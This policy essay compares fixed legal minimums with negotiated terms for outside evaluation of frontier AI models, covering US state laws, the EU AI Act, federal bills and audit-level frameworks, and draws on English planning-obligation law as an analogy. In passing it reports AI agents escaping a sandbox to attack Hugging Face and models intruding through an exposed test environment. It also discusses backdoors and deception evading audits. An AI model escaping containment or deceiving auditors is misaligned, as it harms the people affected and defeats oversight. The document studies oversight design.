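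Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens human existence. But someone could agree with him about the cause and still want a common engineering standard. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is a better-placed opponent. She told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems.

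### Audits before release

Some advocates would go further and make each release depend on an audit. A public body would set the safety standard, an independent auditor would test the largest developers' models against it, and a regulator could block a model that failed. After release, the developer would have to report incidents.

Unlike a disclosure law, this proposal includes the power to block a release. Under a disclosure law, a company can publicly and honestly report that its safety team considers a model dangerous, then release it anyway. It is also easier for a company to delay a release if its rivals must pass the same audit.

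Fixed conditions would require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and auditors cannot yet reliably measure some of the risks. An auditor could therefore block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one, and a company whose dangerous model passed would have an official certificate to show its critics. Supporters answer that other industries also began with immature safety science, and that companies will invest more in measuring a risk if they cannot sell the product until they have measured it.

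### What the laws fix

Existing laws are far more modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares state bills with international rules up to June 2026. It finds that the most burdensome approaches have failed, while laws closer to companies' existing practices have passed. The table below adds the European Commission's evaluation power and two federal proposals.

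| Measure | Status | Developers covered | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California S.B. 53** | Signed September 2025 | Annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used any |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Same test as California | Optional; same disclosure |
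| **Illinois S.B. 315** | Approved by mid-2026 | Developers of covered frontier models | Required, with annual audits from 2028 |
| **EU AI Act, Article 92** | Law | Providers of general-purpose models | When the Commission decides to evaluate a model |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | Independent audits |
| **Anthropic's draft bill** | Private draft, October 2026 | The largest developers | Periodic, by registered evaluators |

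The operations in the table are the calculations a computer performs to train a model. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above California's threshold, from OpenAI and xAI. The law probably covers more, because developers often don't publish how much computation they used. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, but its AI Office can also designate a smaller model as subject to them.

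The California and New York laws barely change an outside evaluator's bargaining position. A developer doesn't have to hire an evaluator, so it can refuse to discuss access, time or publication. If it does hire one, the two sides negotiate those terms as they would without the law. Almost every term in OpenAI's contracts with Apollo and Transluce could therefore be the same under California's S.B. 53.

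Illinois law changes the negotiation because a covered developer cannot go without an auditor. How much this helps will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can see. A developer that must hire an auditor but can pick any firm has a reason to pick the least demanding one. An auditor that reads only finished documents will learn much less in a year than METR could learn in a few weeks with access to Anthropic's internal systems.

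The fines are small for the companies that would pay them. Under S.B. 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines for repeated violations could add up, but a few weeks' head start on a rival may be worth more to a leading developer than a single fine.

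California legislators have also considered regulating the auditors. S.B. 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits, and the private organisations would have set much of the standard for certification. A.B. 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to hold to account, but it doesn't require developers to give them access.

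The legislative history weakens the claim that nobody can bargain down a fixed standard. New York's bill originally required outside evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluations to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. An earlier, much tougher California bill, S.B. 1047, would have imposed duties on auditors and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state bills CSIS examined has the shutdown requirement.

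Companies bargain over fixed conditions too, but they do it before the law passes and mostly in public. After that, a developer in a hurry can't get an exception by offering an evaluator weaker terms. But if companies persuade legislators to weaken the conditions, the weaker version applies to every evaluator.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's information isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. None of the American state laws in the table gives a public authority this power. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and can request access through an API (the interface that lets other software use a model) or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3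 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is a power to investigate, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine a particular model, or do so before release. How useful the access is depends on what officials ask for. The Commission published draft rules for these proceedings in March 2026. Commenting on them, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, warned that external evaluators typically have to work through an API and can't examine a model's weights or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). A Commission expert with only an API might see little more than a paying customer does.

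The AI Office was also still working out who should count as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, asked experts what independence and qualifications the Office should require of the outside organisations that developers use under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The Code itself provides only for "appropriate" evaluator access. A law can therefore impose a duty years before anyone defines the terms it depends on.

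### When the developer writes its own safety plan

Every state law in the table also requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. CSIS found this requirement in all nine of the laws, bills, codes and proposals it compared. The framework describes how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, what it will do about them, and how it protects its models from theft. The law sets the topics the framework must cover, but the company decides most of what to say about them.

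One developer might promise in its framework to give an outside evaluator at least 20 days with every model before release, while a rival promises only to seek outside input where appropriate. If both release a model after giving an evaluator four days, the first developer has broken its framework and can be fined under S.B. 53. The rival has probably done nothing illegal, although it tested no more carefully.

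S.B. 53 punishes a company for breaking its promises but lets it decide how much to promise, and the company's lawyers will notice this when they draft its next framework. The safety policy that OpenAI published to comply with the law seems to promise less about outside evaluators than its older policy did. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why it chose the weaker wording, but the choice is what one would expect under such a law.

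These conditions are fixed in that the same wording applies to every covered developer. However, they can leave the developer with more discretion over external oversight than a negotiated contract does. Under its contract with OpenAI, for example, Transluce can at least hold the company to terms that Transluce helped write.

Defenders of the framework laws can point out that publication lets customers, journalists and legislators compare what companies promise, and that a company that weakens its framework has to do so in public. A false statement about safety can also lead to a fine. A legislature that has made companies write frameworks can later specify what they must contain, which is easier than starting from nothing. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring an audit. But an auditor that compared a company only with its own framework would still miss whatever the framework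 left out.

### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act could replace these state requirements with national ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among its backers when it was introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It came out of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Drawing on the sponsors' summary, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's duties as model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments. These duties grow with the developer's size.

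The bill has not become law. Unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where the Democrats control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that both parties support compulsory rules for frontier developers, but that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote on 1 December that it was unclear what form Congress's efforts would take and that the states might move faster.

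Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome, which matches one of the conditions in the evaluators' letter. Evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. A developer's right to redact the public report would then matter less, because the government would already know about the danger.

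The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model might soon, and foreseeably, cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident recently disclosed by the leading labs caused harm on that scale. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore not justify stopping a model unless the government could show that much worse harm was about to happen.

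Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, possibly including the Illinois audit. A uniform federal condition can lower standards in the strictest state as well as raise them elsewhere, and a state could no longer correct a weak condition by itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

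### The objection about box-ticking

Opponents of fixed duties say companies will learn to satisfy the auditor instead of making their models safer. A developer can assign a team to produce the required documents while the engineers work as before. The auditor then confirms that each document exists, and the public hears that the company passed. This risk grows when the law still requires outdated tests.

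Proponents reply that some checklist items are useful. The intrusions by Anthropic's models happened after a testing partner mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet, and a checklist item about network connections might have prevented them. The scientists' letter similarly describes some of the industry's failures as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

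The reply is less convincing about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had a contained test environment, but its agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability. An inspector checking for "a sandboxed environment" would have found the requirement met. A stricter rule requiring an air gap would have done better because it would have left no connection to exploit, but somebody would have had to foresee the need for it.

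Proponents would address dangers that no checklist covers by fixing what the developer has to prove and leaving the method open. The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for its intended use, and an independent reviewer would look for flaws in it. The evaluators' letter would help by protecting evaluators' choice of methods and encouraging them to publish their disagreements. A developer can still fill a safety case with impressive paperwork, and a hurried reviewer may accept it. But a reviewer who can run new experiments and question engineers in private is much harder to satisfy with documents alone.

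## The case for a fixed minimum with the rest negotiated

Supporters of a fixed minimum want the law to set some terms and leave the rest to negotiation. For example, a law could guarantee that a reviewer may publish its conclusions but let the reviewer and the developer decide which experiments to run. Supporters can accept that the science is not developed enough for legislators to write the tests, but they don't think this is a reason to let a developer bargain over what the public hears. It is difficult to decide which terms the law should fix and which should be negotiated.

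### Principles first, then rules

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues recommended that lawmakers begin with principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and turn more of them into rules as good practices emerge. In the meantime, regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers comply. Developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new model, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices.

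The plan depends on regulators finding it easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. An official who couldn't design a test for deception might still notice that a safety case doesn't cover the hours when the monitors were off.

Schuett and colleagues then considered how specific requirements could be for each of nine safety practices. They would keep requirements for model evaluations abstract, even in voluntary standards, because the best way to bring out a model's abilities varies by model and is usually best known to the developer's staff. They thought reporting requirements could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They placed security between the two, since national security agencies know a lot about protecting secrets but less about attacks peculiar to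 AI.

The same reasoning helps sort the terms of an evaluator's contract. A term is a good candidate for the fixed minimum if its proper content doesn't depend on the model and the developer's interests conflict with the public's. A duty to disclose limits on access meets both conditions. The choice of tests meets only the second, because a developer might prefer easy tests but nobody can say in advance which hard tests a future model will need.

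The weak point is supervision, because without it the developer alone decides what "acceptable" means. Schuett and colleagues therefore asked governments to urgently build up regulators' expertise. They say their advice assumes, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators know less than the companies do. They concede that a regime with more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong.

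### What "appropriate" access could mean

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which is a principle that somebody has to interpret. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed an interpretation. They separate three aspects of access that negotiators tend to run together:

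- **Model access** is what the evaluator can do with the model. With black-box access, it can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens them fully.
- **Model information** covers the training data, the settings in which the model will run, the developer's own test results and its safeguards.
- **The time frame** is how long the evaluator has.

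They combine these into three access levels and match each to one of the standards the Code uses to explain "appropriate". Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Black-box, including the model's reasoning, checkpoints and versions without safety training | Mostly minimal, such as topics excluded from training, but with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
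| **AL2** | Grey-box, including fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data) and log-probabilities | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| **AL3** | White-box, including activations | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

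AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a release with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluation. The researchers based this matching on their own reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently.

Negotiators can see which trades are fair if they consider each aspect separately. Log-probabilities show how likely the model considers each piece of an answer. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it, but one with the right log-probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is. A developer in a hurry could therefore offer log-probabilities to make up for some of the lost testing time. Documents about the training, however, are a poor substitute for deeper access to the model, because a hidden backdoor may escape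 black-box tests even if the evaluator has read every document.

Developers have a reason to resist, since log-probabilities could reveal details of a model's size and architecture. But Charnock and colleagues think that leading developers could use existing safeguards, such as controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements, to provide AL2 today.

Practice has often been below even AL1. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio later had four days with Astra. Developers can also hold down the standard for the lowest level by not offering more, because the Code defines "best practice" largely by what they accept among themselves. The 20 days are useful partly because they don't depend on what companies already do.

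The levels describe the 2026 contracts only roughly. Apollo's four months at OpenAI exceed the time in AL3, and Apollo gets relevant training data, but its published terms include querying checkpoints and not access to activations. A single grade would hide these differences. The levels also don't cover publication, so an evaluator could have AL3 access and no right to tell anyone what it found. Anthropic's tiers do combine access with publication rights, but they are a set of options written by the developer.

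### How much confidence an audit supports

How much a reader can trust an evaluator's report depends on more than access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade the confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What the conclusion supports | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
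| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, some internal information, and the company's own statements | The auditor found no glaring problems in that system | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, internal records, and interviews across departments | The company does what it claims in the areas sampled | Problems elsewhere; sophisticated fraud |
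| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, and unannounced inspections by several teams | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

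The levels expand from one system to the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. A company may run dozens of versions, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who tests only the flagship could honestly report that it is well controlled while the company runs a riskier model internally. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

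"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When it was published in January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. California's S.B. 53 places extra duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. Even a $600,000 audit would cost such a company less than 0.12 percent of a year's revenue. Delay and the demands on its engineers would probably be a greater burden than the fee.

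Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, but they would let auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope if they find something worrying. If methods were negotiated instead, and both sides had to agree on every test, the developer could block any of them. A fixed minimum could prevent this with a standard clause that lets the auditor decide which tests to run, without prescribing the tests themselves.

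### Turning a developer's offer into a duty

The EU AI Act combines negotiation and law quite differently. Under Article 93, a provider can propose commitments, as it would in a contract, and the European Commission can make them legally binding by decision.

Suppose the Commission is worried about how a developer tests its models, and the developer offers to give an independent evaluator 30 business days before each release. If this is only a voluntary promise, the developer might abandon it at the first tight deadline. Once the Commission makes it binding, the developer can't drop it just because a rival has announced an earlier launch.

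Article 93 lets the Commission make a developer's commitments binding but sets no minimum for them. Two developers could offer different commitments, and the Commission might accept a modest one to settle a case quickly. The Commission is still in a better bargaining position than a private evaluator, because it can carry out its own evaluation of the model under Article 92 if the offer is poor. California's attorney general had a similar advantage over OpenAI in 2025, but he had to secure the commitments by contract.

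### One review under a fixed minimum

Suppose a law requires an independent review before each major release, and a developer plans to release a model in five weeks. The law fixes three terms:

- **Independence:** the evaluator has no financial stake in the developer, and its fee doesn't depend on the result.
- **Publication:** the evaluator publishes its conclusions without needing approval. The developer may point out factual errors and remove trade secrets or dangerous details, but not a conclusion.
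- **Disclosure:** the report lists the access that the evaluator requested and didn't get.

The two sides negotiate everything else. The evaluator asks for the final model, permission to fine-tune it, and 20 business days. The developer replies that engineers will still be changing the model until a week before release. This is a real problem, because a long test may cover a version that customers never use. They settle on ten days with a nearly final version and five with the final one, so the evaluator can repeat its most important tests. The developer provides log-probabilities but refuses fine-tuning. The evaluator chooses some existing hacking tests and writes a new one for the model's unusual tools.

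The developer and the evaluator put all the terms in writing before the work begins. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends this because a developer could otherwise restrict access once the evaluator starts following up a worrying result.

The evaluator reports that it found no dangerous hacking ability, but adds that it had 15 days and couldn't fine-tune the model, so it can't rule out an ability that further training would bring out. A customer who plans to fine-tune the model knows from this that the result doesn't cover that use.

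The fixed terms also keep control of the report out of the bargaining. Without them, the developer might offer the full 20 days in return for approval over the text, and an evaluator with no other way to get access might accept. The law prevents both sides from making that trade, so the evaluator doesn't have to resist the offer. The two sides can still trade days for log-probabilities, which affects the quality of the test but not the honesty of the report.

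A drawback of this protection is that SecureBio's current review for Anthropic, which may well be useful, couldn't serve as the required review because it needs the company's approval before publication. A sensible law would let developers commission such reviews privately without counting them towards the requirement.

The three terms also work only if the review is compulsory, as audits will be in Illinois. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the publication rule by not inviting a reviewer.

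Testing time is the hardest item to justify leaving to negotiation. Under these terms the developer could insist on a single day, and the only consequence would be an embarrassing line in the report. That is a good argument for also fixing a minimum number of days, as the EU Code does for most evaluations. For joint testing programmes, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) instead proposes access terms that run for several years and are given in writing to everyone taking part. A lasting arrangement would help an evaluator prepare its tests before a model arrives, which matters when the final version exists for only a week.

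### Whether the minimum becomes the maximum

A company that has met a legal minimum can tell critics it did what the law required, and its lawyers may see no reason to offer more. OpenAI, for example, met the letter of its promise to California by appointing one new nonprofit director. An evaluator may find it harder to get 30 days when the law mentions 20 than when it gives no number.

The evidence on the Code's 20 days is mixed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 days. But some evaluators had received a week or less, so companies seem to have been falling short of 20 days rather than treating it as a limit. OpenAI has since agreed to six weeks with Transluce and four months with Apollo. Those are embedded studies, so they don't prove that a developer would exceed 20 days for a test that delays a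 release.

Even a minimum that everyone treats as a maximum can be an improvement. If three developers give evaluators 4, 5 and 30 days, and a rule moves all three to 20, the total rises from 39 days to 60. The public could still be worse off if the developer that used to give 30 days has the most dangerous model. A rule-maker can reduce this risk by requiring more as models become more capable, as Brundage and colleagues intend with their higher goal for the leading companies. It can also add the principle that riskier models require more than the 20-day minimum. Somebody then has to judge which models are riskier, and the developer will again make the first judgment.

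### How a weak minimum can reduce safety

A weak rule can do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of two companies that develop a product in turn. A creator builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the creator brings the system to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁.

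In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The payoffs are:

- Creator: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the creator's share, and *c₀* and *c₁* determine how much safety costs each company. In an invented example, the companies split the revenue equally, *r* = 2, and *c₀* and *c₁* both equal 1. Each company then earns β₁ minus the square of the safety it adds.

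| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Specialist must reach 0.9** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| **Creator must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without the law, the creator invests because the specialist would add only 0.5 on its own. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.9, the creator can leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist accepts this because a payoff of 0.09 is better than leaving the market with nothing. The product ends up less safe than with no law.

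The rule backfires because it is both weak and applied only to the specialist. In this example, a requirement of 1.2 on the specialist alone would raise safety, though the creator would take nearly all the profit. With suitable requirements on both companies, safety rises and both earn more, because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on the specialist alone backfire across a wide range of settings, as long as the creator would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit without the rule.

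The model applies only indirectly to evaluators' contracts. An evaluator doesn't add safety to a product or share in its sales, and the model assumes a regulator can measure safety exactly, which is far from true of frontier AI. The result is also theoretical, and no one has shown that an evaluation rule has backfired in this way.

But a developer could rely on an evaluator much as the creator relies on the specialist. If a law made outside reviewers responsible for finding dangerous abilities and asked little of the developer, the developer might cut its own testing and wait for their report. The reviewers would then have 15 days to find what an internal team used to spend months looking for. AEF-1 is open to a mild form of this problem because it is adopted by evaluators rather than developers. A fixed minimum would be safer if it also required developers to run their own tests and give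 the evaluator the results.

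## Whether negotiation adapts conditions or weakens them

A fixed minimum still leaves a lot to bargaining, such as how long an evaluator tests a model. A developer may ask for a shorter test because its engineers will be changing the model until the last week, or because it wants to release early, and the evaluator often can't tell which. English planning law has the same problem and is a useful comparison because the same builders face both a negotiated obligation and a fixed charge, and the government has paid researchers to find out how much each raises.

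### How a section 106 agreement works

A builder in England generally needs planning permission from the local council. Under section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, the two can sign an agreement in which the builder takes on obligations that make an otherwise unacceptable development acceptable. Most of the value comes from affordable homes, which people rent or buy below the market price, but builders may also have to pay for school places or a new road junction. The bargaining usually goes like this:

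1. The council's local plan states what it expects from builders, for example that 30 percent of new homes be affordable.
2. The builder applies for permission, and council officers ask for specific obligations.
3. A builder that thinks it can't afford them submits a viability assessment, and the council may ask for less.
4. The council's planning committee votes to grant permission, subject to a signed agreement. The two sides then settle the details.
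5. The builder pays, or builds what it promised, as the development reaches agreed stages. It can ask the council to change the agreement along the way.

A viability assessment is a financial forecast for one site. The builder estimates what the finished development will be worth (the gross development value), subtracts the cost of the land, the construction and the obligations, and compares the remainder with a reasonable profit, which government guidance suggests is 15 to 20 percent of the gross development value. If the forecast profit is lower, the builder can say that it won't build unless the council reduces the obligations.

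The builder knows its own costs much better than the council does. The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found in *Improving local areas through developer funding* (2025) that councils struggle to challenge builders' forecasts because they don't know whether the figures are realistic. Large builders hire consultants and lawyers to reduce their contributions, and some consultants work for councils as well as builders. Lord, Dunning and colleagues (2020), in *The Incidence, Value and Delivery of Planning Obligations and Community Infrastructure Levy*, quoted a council officer who called viability "a dark art".

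Councils have some protection if their plan is up to date. They should then assume that builders can afford what the plan requires, and a builder that claims otherwise has to show why its site is different. But in February 2025 only 86 of 308 councils had a plan less than five years old.

### The fixed charge

The Community Infrastructure Levy came into force in 2010. *The Impact of the Community Infrastructure Levy on English Local Authorities' Planning* (Falco and Kleinhans, 2019) describes the levy as a response to complaints that negotiated obligations made planning slow, opaque and unaccountable.

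Each council decides whether to have a levy. If it wants one, it works out what builders in its area can afford, proposes rates in pounds per square metre, consults the public and submits the rates to an independent examiner. The builder's bill is the rate multiplied by the floor space the development adds. The levy applies to most developments that add a home or at least 100 square metres. A builder can't negotiate a lower rate for its own site. The council can spend the money on roads, schools or clinics anywhere in its area, but not on affordable housing.

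Councils therefore consider viability under both systems. They do it in advance for a whole area under the levy, but may have to do it again for each site under section 106.

### One site under both systems

Suppose a builder plans 100 homes of 100 square metres each, which would sell for £300,000 each, on land that costs £4 million. The council wants 30 affordable homes and £400,000 for a school. A housing association will pay £180,000 for each affordable home, so the builder loses £120,000 on each one, and the obligations cost it £4 million in total. To make the comparison even, suppose a council relying only on the levy charges £400 per square metre, which also comes to £4 million.

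The builder says that construction will cost £18.5 million. The council suspects that the true figure is £17 million, but can't prove it.

| Arrangement | Builder's profit if construction costs £17 million | Builder's profit if it costs £18.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Section 106, 30 affordable homes** | £5.0 million (19%) | £3.5 million (13%) |
| **Section 106, cut to 15 affordable homes** | £6.8 million (24%) | £5.3 million (19%) |
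| **Levy only** | £5.0 million (17%) | £3.5 million (12%) |

The council signs the same agreement whether the builder is telling the truth or exaggerating. If it is telling the truth, building 30 affordable homes would leave it with a 13 percent profit, and it may well abandon the site. By accepting 15 affordable homes, the council then gets 100 homes that probably wouldn't be built otherwise. If the builder is exaggerating, it could have made 19 percent with 30 affordable homes, and the council has given it £1.8 million for nothing.

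The profit target is also open to argument, because the guidance permits both 15 and 20 percent. On the builder's figures, a 15 percent target allows 25 affordable homes, while a 20 percent target allows only 11.

Under the levy, a builder gains nothing by exaggerating its costs, because it owes £4 million regardless. But an honest builder with an expensive site can't get a reduction, and might decide not to build for a profit of 12 percent.

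### What each route raises

Lord and colleagues surveyed every council in England for the government and estimated national totals from the 41 percent that replied. The National Audit Office found that the government had commissioned no later study of this kind. The housing ministry instead adds up figures from statements that councils publish each year.

| Value agreed | 2016–17 (survey) | 2018–19 (survey) | 2022–23 (ministry) |
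|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 106** | £5.1 billion | £5.9 billion | £4.9 billion |
| **Councils' levies** | £0.8 billion | £0.8 billion | £0.6 billion |
| **Mayor of London's levy** | £0.2 billion | £0.2 billion | Not included |
| **Total** | £6.0 billion | £7.0 billion | £5.5 billion |

The drop in the last column may not reflect a real fall in contributions, because some councils published no statement and the ministry leaves out schools and roads that builders construct themselves. All the figures show what builders agreed to provide, which can be more than they deliver.

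In 2018–19 negotiation accounted for 85 percent of builders' total contributions. This is weak evidence of which system is tougher on builders, because affordable housing made up two-thirds of the total and the levy can't pay for it. The opinions of councils that had used both systems are more informative. Of those that charged the levy and gave a view, 60 percent thought it had increased their total contributions and 23 percent thought it had reduced them. One council with many small sites said its income had risen because small builders now had to pay. Some councils with weaker property markets said they were getting less.

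Negotiated obligations seem to adapt to the economy. Their agreed value fell by a third in real terms between 2007–08 and 2011–12, after the financial crisis, and had more than recovered by 2018–19. Part of the fall must have come from builders starting fewer projects.

### Renegotiation, delay and uneven skill

Parties can keep bargaining after they sign an agreement. The share of councils that renegotiated at least one existing agreement rose from 36 percent in 2011–12 to 65 percent in 2016–17, then fell to 46 percent in 2018–19. They often changed the type or amount of affordable housing. Most councils that received requests to renegotiate agreed to at least one. These percentages count councils, not agreements, so a council that reopened one agreement out of fifty counts the same as one that reopened all fifty.

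Builders renegotiated more in 2016–17, when the worst of the crisis had passed, than in 2011–12. This suggests that they may have asked for changes opportunistically, and not only when they were in trouble, but the evidence is weak because builders in 2016–17 may have been reviving projects that had stalled years earlier.

The evidence that builders use delay as a tactic is stronger. One officer told Lord and colleagues that builders readily accept requests until the committee has voted, then "play hard ball" over the evidence for those requests. On one large site, a builder was still arguing in 2019 about an agreement that should have followed a vote in 2016. About four in five councils said negotiating section 106 agreements delays permission, and 61 percent of levy-charging councils that gave a view thought the levy was faster.

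Councils can benefit from delay as well. A week before one vote, a builder discovered that the council wanted all the affordable homes to meet an extra design standard that wasn't in the council's policy. The builder thought it would win an appeal, but appealing would have taken 12 months, so it gave in. Negotiation strengthened that condition because waiting would have cost the builder more than complying.

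The outcome depends heavily on who negotiates. Only 30 percent of councils had a designated negotiator in 2018–19. An officer at one council said some colleagues held meeting after meeting to get the most out of builders, while others asked for nothing. The National Audit Office reports that 58 percent of local authorities had trouble recruiting planners in 2022, and many experienced planners prefer private firms.

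A rule about which arguments count can help a weak negotiator. Builders used to argue that they had paid too much for their land to afford the obligations. After the government revised its guidance in 2018, an officer at one council said that this argument no longer worked and that builders argued less. The council still negotiated over each site.

### The replacement levy that never came

In August 2020 the government proposed replacing most of both systems with one compulsory infrastructure levy. The rate would be fixed so that builders couldn't negotiate their contributions down. The bill would be calculated once the development was complete, so that councils gained if land values rose. Parliament granted the necessary powers in 2023.

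In March 2023 the ministry proposed, in its *Technical consultation on the Infrastructure Levy*, to phase in the levy over ten years. Respondents objected that the levy was too complex and might produce fewer affordable homes. Because builders would pay only at the end of a project, councils would also have to borrow to build schools and roads before the money arrived. In June about 30 organisations asked the government not to go ahead with the levy in that form.

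A new government abandoned the levy in July 2024. In a written answer that October, reproduced in Streetguide's *Planning Obligations* (2024), ministers said they didn't think it was the best way to provide affordable housing and infrastructure. Charities and groups representing local government had signed the letter as well as builders, so the builders' lobbying alone doesn't explain the decision. Many of the people whom a fixed charge would have protected from bargaining thought this one would leave them worse off.

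The government has since tried to standardise the wording of agreements. Matthew Pennycook, the housing minister, said in January 2026 that negotiating them had become "synonymous with inefficiency and delay" (Mondaq, *S106 Consultation*). The ministry has drafted template agreements for sites of 10 to 49 homes. *New Section 106 Template Proposals For Medium-sized Developments* (Neve, 2026) says that national policy since August 2026 has been to use relevant model obligations unless there are strong reasons not to. *S106 Consultation* warns that councils would still be free to use their own documents, which could undo much of the benefit.

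### What carries over to AI agreements

An AI developer's claim that deeper access would take its engineers three weeks to arrange is even harder to check than the builder's claim that construction will cost £18.5 million. A council can hire a public valuer or look at building costs nearby, but nobody publishes how much work it takes to prepare a model for outside testing. The National Audit Office suggested that the government consider open-book costing, in which builders would show their actual costs. A developer could similarly show an evaluator its engineering plan before asking for a narrower test.

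AI developers can also renegotiate after an evaluator has announced an assessment and scheduled its staff, when the evaluator doesn't want to cancel. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five days with Astra, then reduced them to four.

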